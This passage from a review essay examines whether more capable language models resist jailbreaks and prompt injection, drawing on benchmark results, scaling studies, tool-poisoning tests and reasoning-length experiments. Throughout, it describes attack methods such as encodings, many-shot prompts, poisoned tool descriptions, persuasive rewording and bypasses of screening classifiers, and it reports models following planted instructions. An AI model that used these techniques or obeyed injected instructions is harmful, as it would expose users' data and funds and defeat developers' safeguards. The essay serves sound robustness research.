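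Howe and colleagues also varied how long the attacker kept trying. Attack success rose smoothly with the computing power spent, whatever the size of the model. Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more rounds of changes to the string to succeed, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. Each round also takes more computing power on a larger model, because the attacker has to run the model. Since larger models also take more computing power to train, the researchers divided the attacker's computing power by the amount used in training. By this measure, larger models were usually still somewhat harder to attack, but attacks used only a tiny fraction of the training computing power. On the spam task, attacks reached a 50% success rate with about a millionth of that amount per message.

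The seventh test used chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had already had safety training. The attacker tried to make them answer harmful questions that they had refused when asked plainly. In this test, robustness rose with every increase in size. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training. That is plausible, but the chat models also differed from the classifiers in having to write an answer instead of choosing a label. In addition, the smallest chat model refused only 56% of the harmful questions before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest. Its attack success rate therefore covers only the questions it was most inclined to refuse, which probably makes it look more robust than it was.

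The classification results are good evidence that capability can help a model resist attack, as it did with the film reviews, but does not guarantee robustness, since the word-length and spam tasks are clear exceptions. They are weaker evidence about manipulation in the everyday sense. The flat-earth argument of Yudkowsky and Soares gives little reason to expect larger models to resist a string of near-nonsense, because the string contains no false claim that a knowledgeable model could check against other facts. The models tested were also small by current standards.

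### Comparisons between developers

Most other evidence comes from finished models that different companies trained in different ways. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran one automated attack against ten models of 12 billion to 1 trillion parameters from eight developers. The attacker, also a language model, held conversations with each target, adapted to refusals and tried to obtain 100 kinds of harmful output. It obtained 96% to 100% of them from six models and 42% to 78% from the other four.

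Young reports a correlation of −.12 between the models' ranking by size and their ranking by attack success (p = .74). Larger models were very slightly harder to attack, but the link could easily be due to chance. With only ten models, the 95% interval would run from roughly −.7 to .6, so greater size could make models much harder to attack or considerably easier. The direction of the correlation depends on one model, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length before answering. It was among the two largest models and resisted attack best. Without it, Young's published rates give a correlation of about +.2, with larger models slightly easier to attack.

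The attack was also so effective that some real differences between models don't show up in the success rates. Mistral Large 3 and Cogito 2.1 are almost exactly the same size, and the attack succeeded on 100% of requests for Mistral and 96% for Cogito. But working through the 100 requests took 893 queries for Mistral and 10,325 for Cogito. That difference would matter to an attacker who paid for each query, and a correlation based on success rates doesn't capture it.

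Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven smaller models, from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 250 prompts each. They found a correlation of −.64, a fairly strong tendency for larger models to resist better, but with seven models a correlation has to reach about .79 to be statistically significant. They conclude that size does not predict robustness, but seven models are too few to show that either.

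Their results also depended heavily on how the answers were judged. A simple program that looked for stock refusal phrases put the failure rate of Llama 3.1 8B at 40.8%, the worst of the seven models tested. A language model that read the answers put it at 18.4%, the second best. The program had counted some refusals as successful attacks because they contained curly apostrophes and its list of phrases used straight ones. The second judge is also questionable, because it was Phi-4, one of the seven models tested, and nobody had yet properly checked its verdicts against human ones.

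More seriously, both studies mix the effect of size with the effect of each developer's training. In Niloy and Rahaman's study, Mistral 7B failed on 62.0% of prompts and Qwen2.5 7B on 29.2%, though the two are the same size. Mistral 7B also gave at least partly harmful answers to 46% of requests that involved no trick, which suggests its training did little to make it refuse. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking models only in cases they had first handled correctly.

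Comparing models from a single developer removes some of these differences. In Young's study, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests against OpenAI's 21-billion-parameter open model and 73% against its 117-billion-parameter one. In Niloy and Rahaman's study, Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model failed on 30.8% of prompts, and its two 8-billion-parameter models failed on 18.4% and 17.2%. Larger models did better in both comparisons, although the OpenAI difference is small enough to be chance. Comparing models from different developers can suggest the opposite, since Mistral's 675-billion-parameter model failed every time and so did worse than OpenAI's 21-billion-parameter one.

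Developers' choices can also make capability seem to protect models more than it does. Newer models tend to be more capable, but they have often had more safety training too, so they might resist attacks better even if capability contributed nothing. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison has the same weakness. Neither a near-zero correlation across developers nor a strong one would therefore show whether capability itself helps models resist attacks.

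### Prompt injection in deployed models

Differences between developers are still informative when they are large and the models face the same attacks. Gray Swan, which makes the Shade attacker, built a benchmark of prompt injections with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to make AI agents leak private data, destroy files or send money. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked against several models.

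Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has results for 1,130 of these attacks in 28 scenarios. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table shows how often an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once.

| Model | July set | September set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
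| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (the same model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards) | – | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

The gap between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's is much larger than most of the gaps within either company. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. Capability is unlikely to explain this gap. Anthropic describes its Opus and Mythos classes as more capable than Sonnet 5, yet attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded less than a third as often as attacks on Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. The success rate barely changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it fell by nearly two thirds from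 Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

The most natural explanation is that some developers have done more, or more effective, work against prompt injection. Anthropic calls this work one of its highest priorities. But neither card shows how much effort any company put into it, so the explanation is an inference from the results. Anthropic published the comparison and helped build the benchmark. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special defences against prompt injection, while Gray Swan tested competitors through their public services, which may have had extra protection. That difference would favour the competitors, so it cannot explain why they did worse.

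Within the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable version was also the most robust. Howe and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety-trained Qwen2.5 models, and we would expect it if more capable models benefit more from similar training. Among Anthropic's models, robustness tracks capability less closely. Opus 5 resisted attacks slightly better than Mythos 5 in July and better than Fable 5 in September, although Anthropic considered Fable 5 its most capable generally available model when it released Opus 5. Fable 5.1, which is more capable than all of them on most tests, was the most robust.

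### Known attacks and attackers that adapt

These low rates come from fixed sets of attacks that people wrote against other models. When Gray Swan enlarged the set between July and September, Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Part of the increase may have come from the test conditions, because some requests to Opus 5 in September went to an older model. Still, a model's result depends on which attacks are in the set. Anthropic also left models that people had attacked directly in the competitions out of the September comparison, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but none of the models in it faced attacks designed for them.

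How robust a model appears can depend more on the choice of attack than on anything about the model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked a reward model, which scores other models' answers during training. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score only 2.3% of the time. But a program allowed up to 512 rounds of small edits to a bad answer made it outscore the good one in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the kind of edit. Tamber and colleagues warn that allowing fewer rounds would have made the model look more robust than it was.

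Anthropic therefore also reports results against attackers that adapt. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each one. In September, Gray Swan added a stronger version, trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. Shade also attacked models that operated a computer through its graphical interface. For the browser tests, Anthropic used attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7. The figures below are the share of single attempts that succeeded when the model had time to reason but lacked the special defences against prompt injection.

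| Model | Coding, earlier attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 0.07% | 2.6% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 0.18% | 2.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 2.3% | 0.28% |

The stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in nine attempts out of ten, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The same model had withstood 98% of attackers with 15 attempts on the July benchmark. Anthropic considers the test far easier for the attacker than real life, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios used to score it. The result still shows that a highly capable model with extensive safety training can remain easy to exploit for someone who prepares well enough.

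The models' ranking also changes from column to column. Sonnet 5, the least capable of the four, was the hardest to attack in coding and browsing but among the easiest in computer use. Its good results may not mean it is more robust in general. Gray Swan trained the earlier coding attacker on older Claude models, and the browser attacks came from tests on an Opus model, so they may work less well on a model from a different class.

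The figures for the Fable models and Opus 5 include responses from older models. Anthropic runs separate programs that screen for dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology, and when one of them blocks a request, an older model answers instead. In the test with the earlier coding attacker, 95% of the valid responses credited to Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, the share was about 64%, and every successful attack was on the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

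That near-perfect result may overstate Fable 5.1's robustness, because the model received only requests that had not triggered the blocking program, and these may have contained weaker attacks. The episode is better evidence about the system as a whole. A safeguard against helping with cyberattacks sent requests to an older model that was more vulnerable to a different danger. Customers are exposed to the weaknesses of whichever model answers, so the newer model's robustness is of limited use if the older one answers most requests.

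The July card allows a cleaner comparison because it has results from before Anthropic included these substitutions in its prompt injection tests. In the earlier browser test, attacks succeeded on 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Anthropic describes its two models as comparable on many capability tests, so the eightfold difference must come largely from something other than capability, most likely their training. Anthropic had previously reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, which would have been a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks in a browser.

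Defences outside the model also made a large difference. Anthropic uses "probes" to check material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. Against the stronger coding attacker, probes cut the attacker's success rate from 90.9% to 18.2% for Opus 5 and from 56.9% to 12.8% for Fable 5.1. But the attacker still succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 against Fable 5.1. In the browser test, probes combined with a program that blocks dangerous actions stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. These results are consistent with the premise that specific defences protect a target, although the browser attacks had not been developed against those defences.

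### A newer model that was easier to persuade

Prompt injection tests do not measure how well a model resists its own user. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence) compared three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking model tried each request in two ways. In the first, it searched for a wording that worked, using the target's replies to improve its next attempts. In the second, it reworded the request once in a persuasive form, without feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different developer, agreed that the answer was harmful.

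| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5.1, the newest and most capable of the three, was the easiest to jailbreak. One persuasive message worked against it almost as often as an entire search, while the same approach almost never worked against Fable 5.

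Fable 5's low rates are partly due to empty replies, which cannot be harmful. It returned nothing to 44% of attempts, perhaps because one of Anthropic's blocking programs had intervened. Among attempts that got an answer, search succeeded at fairly similar rates against all three models (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1). Persuasion rates still differed, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. So when Fable 5 did answer, it was not much better than the others at resisting search, but it does seem to have been much better at resisting persuasion.

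Franco changed the attacker between the two rounds of the study. An older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one with 27 billion attacked Fable 5.1. If the newer attacker was better, Fable 5.1 would look weaker than it is. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success rates about equally for persuasion and search, whereas the rate for persuasion rose far more. This argument is not very strong, because better writing could help persuasion more than search. The persuasion test depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single message, while a search lets even an attacker that writes poorly learn from its failures. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would show whether the change of attacker affected the results, and treats only the direction of the difference as reliable.

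The comparison with Opus 4.8 is also less secure because it depends on how many judges must agree that an answer is harmful. If one judge's vote is enough, attacks succeed slightly more often against the older Opus 4.8 (10.4%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.9%). Fable 5.1 is the weakest only when at least three judges must agree. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule.

Anthropic's tests, which did not use Franco's attackers, give some support to the direction of the result. According to the September card, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also more willing than Opus 5 to believe users who claimed, without proof, to have permission for something. Yet it had the best result of any Claude model on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. A model can apparently get better at ignoring strangers'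 instructions on a web page while getting worse at refusing a plausible request from its user.

Robustness also varied sharply by subject. On requests for psychological manipulation, the two methods together succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. On cybersecurity, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic gives the Fable models additional safeguards in some areas, including cybersecurity. Franco's study cannot separate the effect of those safeguards from that of the models' training, but general capability would not explain why Fable 5.1 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and worse on most other subjects.

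## Does better comprehension open new attacks?

Greater capability does not reliably make a model robust, and it might also create new weaknesses. A message can mislead a target only if the target understands it and can act on it. Each new skill, such as reading another language or operating a new tool, therefore gives attackers a new kind of message to try. If safety training did not cover that kind of message, a capable model may do what the attacker wants, while a weaker one would not understand the request.

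### Why safety training can lag behind ability

This idea goes back largely to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who distinguished two ways in which safety training can fail.

Wei and colleagues called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction to a request that the model would have to disobey in order to refuse. To check whether this conflict mattered, they reversed one set of such instructions so that it no longer discouraged refusal. The attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero.

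The other is "mismatched generalisation", which means that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle. A model learns its general abilities from a large and varied body of text, but safety training uses far fewer examples. The model may learn to read a code that appears in the general text but never in the safety examples. It can then follow requests written in that code, but it hasn't been trained to refuse the harmful ones.

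Mismatched generalisation is the clearer reason to expect more capable models to be easier to exploit. Wei and colleagues argue that scale will not remove competing objectives, because developers train the model to pursue goals that conflict. But scale can worsen the mismatch by adding abilities that safety training does not cover. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot block a coded request that it cannot read.

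### Requests that weaker models could not read

Wei and colleagues put 32 harmful requests into a standard computer encoding and sent them to three models, then labelled the replies by hand.

| Model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 gave only one harmful answer, but it refused only two requests. Most of the time it did not understand what it had received. GPT-4 refused far more often but still gave many more harmful answers. Counting only the harmful answers would therefore make GPT-3.5 look much more robust than GPT-4.

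Other attacks worked better on the weaker model. One popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Claude. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request made with this kind of prompt.

For each of the 32 requests, at least one tested method worked on each of the three models. Comprehension changed which attacks worked, but it made little difference to an attacker who could choose the method. The models also differed in their safety training, so the encoding result shows how comprehension can open an attack, but not how much capability adds to the overall risk.

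### Learning from examples

Models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as a few sentences with their translations. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues exploited this ability by filling long prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then adding the request they wanted answered. On several tasks, five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The attack had only recently become practical, because earlier models could not take in such long prompts.

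The effect followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply)] = Cn^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and the left side falls as a harmful reply becomes more likely. C sets the starting level, α determines how quickly additional examples help the attacker, and K is the level the curve approaches with unlimited examples. If K is zero, halving the left side takes 2^(1/α) times as many examples. An attacker would need 16 times as many against a model with an α of 0.25, but only four times as many if α were 0.5.

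Anil and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger ones tended to have a higher α, so attackers needed fewer examples. This is better evidence that capability can make a model easier to exploit than the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, because the models came from one family and had similar training. But their comparison covers only one method of attack, so it doesn't show how well the larger models resisted others.

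Ordinary safety training made a harmful reply less likely at the start but did not reduce α. Attackers needed longer prompts, but the attack still worked with a long enough one. Models learn harmless tasks from examples according to the same kind of power law, so a defence that blocked learning from examples altogether would also remove a useful ability. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law for the attack in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

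### Being fooled and carrying out the attack

A prompt injection does the damage the attacker intended only if the model accepts the planted instruction and then carries it out. A weak model can look robust because it accepts the instruction but fails to carry it out.

Suppose a weak model accepts 60% of injections but completes only 30% of the tasks it accepts. The attack success rate is 0.60 × 0.30, or 18%. A strong model accepts only 30% of injections but completes 90% of those tasks, so its rate is 27%. The strong model is fooled half as often, yet attacks on it succeed 50% more often. The weak model's low rate would also rise as its skills improved. If it completed 90% of the tasks it accepted but was no harder to fool, the rate would triple to 54%.

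The 27% is the relevant figure for someone whose agent has access to their bank account today, but the acceptance rates are a better guide to whether the strong model has become more gullible.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models as agents in simulated settings such as email and banking, and found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Command R+ completed 25% of user tasks when not under attack, and attackers achieved their goals in 1% of cases. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 48%. Across the ten models, the published figures give a correlation of about .73 between the rate of completing ordinary tasks and the rate of successful attacks (95% interval roughly .2 to .9). Claude 3 Opus was a clear exception. It completed 67% of ordinary tasks, but attacks on it succeeded only 11% of the time.

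Debenedetti and colleagues call the trend "potentially unsurprising", because weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works. One attack required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker. It never fully succeeded against GPT-4o, which often did only one of the two.

Dividing each model's attack success rate by the share of ordinary tasks it completed gives a rough estimate of how often the model accepted an injection. The estimate is 69% for GPT-4o, 58% for Llama 3 70B, 43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 17% for Claude 3 Opus and 4% for Command R+. With this correction, the correlation with capability falls to about .37, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with ten models. Much of the original trend may therefore reflect skill at carrying out attacks. The correction could be too large, though, because some of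 the attackers' tasks took a single step and were probably easier than ordinary ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a more direct check that AgentDojo allows, in which testers give a model the attacker's task as an ordinary request and see whether the model can do it.

*WASP*, a 2025 benchmark for web-browsing agents by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, separately measures how often an injection diverts the agent at any point and how often the agent finishes the attacker's task. Injections partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but even the best agents often could not complete the attacker's task. *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence", and this protection should disappear as agents improve.

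### Poisoned tools

Agents read a description of each tool they can use. In tool poisoning, an attacker publishes a tool with instructions hidden in its description, and an agent connected to that tool may follow them when using other, legitimate tools.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 20 model settings on 1,348 such cases. The attack succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini and 14.9% against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible because they follow instructions better.

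Their results within the Qwen3 family are less consistent. With extended reasoning switched off, the models failed in 14.0% of cases at 8 billion parameters, 5.1% at 14 billion, 23.7% at 32 billion and 17.2% at 235 billion. The conclusion that larger Qwen3 models are more vulnerable depends on comparing the 8-billion version with the 32-billion one.

The scoring also missed some attacks that misled a model, because it counted an attack as successful only if the model misused a legitimate tool. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model followed the poisoned description but called the poisoned tool instead of a legitimate one. Explicit refusals were rare, at under 3% even for the model that refused most often.

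Results from July 2026 look different for some developers. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using 12 software packages that connect models to tools. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Opus 4.8 and 1.9% against Sonnet 5, compared with 12.5% against the older Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% against the older Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's newer model was more vulnerable than its predecessor, with attacks succeeding 43.7% of the time against Mistral Large 3 and 21.6% against Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the developers' investment in safety is the most plausible explanation.

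Opus 4.8 explicitly refused, citing the poisoned description, in 223 of its 530 valid tests. A model has to understand a description to refuse because of it, so comprehension can help the defender as well as the attacker.

A low attack success rate is harder to interpret without such refusals. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded only 3.6% of the time in this study, compared with 70.9% in MCPTox. The model may have resisted these attacks better or struggled to use the tools. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well the models did their tasks without an attack, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

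A model can also carry out an attack without being fooled. In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model correctly described the instructions as a prompt injection and then followed them.

### What became of these openings

Familiar disguises now rarely work on at least some leading models. The Italian study that found Fable 5.1 easier to persuade than its predecessor also tested six fixed disguises, including encodings and role play, on two older models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 (0.17%) succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) against Fable 5. These rates are far below those Wei and colleagues found in 2023, though the Italian study used a stricter rule for counting an answer as harmful. It did not test these disguises on Fable 5.1.

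The success rates alone don't show why these disguises stopped working. Developers had known about them for years and could have trained against them, which would fit the view that robustness takes targeted work. Another possibility is that a model that recognises a coded request as harmful might apply what it learned from ordinary harmful requests, without any training on that code.

Defenders have also made progress against long prompts full of examples. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the original study, reports that in one case, modifying the prompt before the model answered cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a later defence that substantially reduced such attacks on several models while largely preserving the models' usefulness.

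Models can still be vulnerable to less familiar inputs. Shaikh and Montaruli found that poisoned descriptions in Chinese or German that presented data theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time across all models, compared with 22.9% for all attacks together. They take this as a sign that safety training works less well outside English, but the appeal to compliance may also have contributed, so the result is only suggestive. Hidden or invisible characters, by contrast, never worked in 209 tests, perhaps because the models did not decode them. If so, a model that learned to read them would also need to learn to distrust them.

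### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, because the model has to decode a disguised request or keep up a role while it works on the question. A successful attack on a weak model may therefore give the attacker little of value.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss for five Claude models. They compared the models' scores on multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, with and without 28 jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, with the maximum time to reason, lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not.

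This raises the harm per successful attack. If the two models had the same normal score, Haiku 4.5 would keep 67% of it under attack and Opus 4.6 would keep 92%. Attackers would then get the same number of correct answers from both models if attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded about 28% less often. The actual reduction needed is larger because Opus 4.6 also has a higher normal score. A developer could therefore cut the attack success rate by a quarter from one model to the next and still release a model that gives attackers more help.

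The loss also depended on the task, averaging 21.8% across all five models on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate how useful a jailbroken model would be for a long project.

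The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested left the question readable and added text designed to get past the separate program that screens for harmful exchanges, so it did not depend on the model's ability to read a cipher. The program let through 92% to 100% of the attempts on the three models it protected, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its score. Better comprehension opens some attacks, but an attacker does not necessarily need them.

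### Is there a human parallel?

A fraud written in technical jargon can work only on people who understand the jargon. A fake warning about an expired security certificate means little to someone who has never run a website, and nobody can trick a person into changing a setting they cannot find. Troy Hunt's knowledge of login pages similarly made him more vulnerable, because it let him explain away the empty password box.

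People may also show something like mismatched generalisation. Employees who learn to spot suspicious emails might not apply the same caution to a phone call or a shared document. Similarly, evolved vigilance might not extend to fake login pages.

The parallel is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Experiments on myside bias, motivated numeracy and false headlines used material that every participant could read, so they cannot show what happens when only some people understand the trick. The closest result is probably from Burgoyne and colleagues, who found that better reasoners did worse on a medical-test problem, but the reason is uncertain and nobody was trying to deceive them.

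To test whether understanding a technical fraud makes people more vulnerable to it, researchers could send the same harmless imitation to experts and novices, then record who understood it, who believed it and who was able to follow its instructions. Counting the victims of real technical frauds would not answer this question, because criminals presumably send such frauds to people with technical jobs.

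## Does longer reasoning protect a model or help it rationalise?

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users or developers can often limit its length. Researchers call this inference-time reasoning. Longer reasoning uses more computing power per answer and generally makes a model more capable without changing its weights. Researchers can therefore raise a model's capability while keeping its safety training constant, which they can't do when they compare finished models from different developers.

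The human evidence suggests two opposite predictions. If people are fooled mainly because they answer too quickly, a model that deliberates should notice tricks it would otherwise miss. But if people mostly reason towards conclusions they already favour, longer reasoning gives them more chances to talk themselves into a mistake, as Troy Hunt did when he explained away the empty password box. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives an account of motivated numeracy that fits the second prediction, in which a person's political identity influences the first step of their reasoning and then every later one, so the reasoning becomes more biased as it gets longer. This is a theoretical account of people, and it may not apply to AI models.

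### Reasoning time and attack success

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models reasoned. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and told the models nothing about the attacks. In some tests, a model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, or give the right answer plus one. Longer attacks and repeated attempts worked better, but at any fixed level of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Reasoning also stopped most attacks that planted instructions on web pages.

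A little reasoning sometimes made a model easier to exploit than almost none did. When the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven, a model with very little time to reason failed to follow the attacker's pattern at all. That failure protected it until it had more time, much as agents are protected when they are not capable enough to finish an attacker's task.

Longer reasoning no longer helped when an attacking program had up to 25 tries at rewording a harmful request. The program succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since much information has both harmless and harmful uses. Once the attacker removes the stated harmful purpose, answering may no longer break the model's rules, although the scoring program still compares the answer with the original request. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but the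 attacker still gets the information.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. If attempts at each level were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of success per attempt would have halved, from about 9% at the lowest level to 4% at the highest. But someone with 25 attempts would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once at the highest level, compared with nine in ten at the lowest. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts, so these figures are rough.

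Young reports a much larger effect for one pair of models. The automated attack obtained 97% of the harmful outputs it sought from Kimi K2 but 42% from Kimi K2 Thinking. Successful attacks took an average of 1.6 turns against Kimi K2 and 17.2 against Kimi K2 Thinking. Young attributes the whole difference to reasoning, treating the two as one model with extended reasoning switched off or on. But the study lists them as separate models, so their training may have differed too. Young also cites another team's tests of DeepSeek models, in which attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time against the reasoning model R1 and 39.1% against its non-reasoning counterpart.

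In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated OpenAI's experiment on 12 open models, forcing each to reason for a set length, from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time at the shortest length and about 75% at the longest. It also became better at keeping a secret that its developer had put in its prompt. Longer reasoning again made little difference on harmful requests.

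Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on planted instructions mainly to their own prompt, which told the models not to follow any instructions in the data. In Stanovich's account of people, ability likewise helps most when the instructions tell everyone what to set aside. Longer reasoning seems to help a model apply a rule it already has, but less so when the rule is vague or the model does not see that it applies. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) similarly proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, extra reasoning would add most to models that are already robust.

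### Attacks on the reasoning itself

Users can read the reasoning of some models, so Wu and colleagues also checked the reasoning for malicious content, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. The robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model against planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. This is partly because, as with repeated attempts, every extra token is another chance for something malicious to appear.

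This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a model could be counted as failing when it repeats a planted instruction in its reasoning while deciding to ignore it. If the agent then behaves correctly, the user has lost nothing. The risk is real if an attacker can read a password in the reasoning, or if the model uses tools while it reasons and acts on the instruction before it finishes.

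An attacker can also try to cut the reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this and made o1-mini easier to attack, though o1-preview was much more resistant. They point out that defenders can watch for unusually short reasoning.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, interfered more directly by writing the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. In one version, the model had to solve a problem after its reasoning began with a fragment about an unrelated topic, such as photosynthesis. Larger models were better at judging whether such text was relevant when asked, but they recovered less well when a short fragment appeared in their own reasoning. Among DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the smallest scored 1.3 times as high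 as the largest. Two other model families had similar results.

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures. In 28, it carried on with the wrong problem. It stopped to check its work in 29 of the 30, but checked only the steps of that wrong problem. Adding an instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

The same pattern appeared when the planted text contained a harmful request, and the smallest model in each family was the most robust. When the attack came through the user's message instead, larger R1-Distill models resisted better than smaller ones. So greater size made these models easier to exploit, but only by someone who could write into their reasoning, which normally requires control of the software that runs the model. Yang and colleagues suggest that text from web searches or other tools might offer another route, but they did not test this. The models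 were not rationalising either, because they had no motive to reach a conclusion about photosynthesis and just continued from where the planted text left off.

### Are more capable models harder to talk out of a correct answer?

Persuasion experiments are closer to the human studies. Typically, a model answers a factual question correctly, and then a user or another model pushes for a wrong answer.

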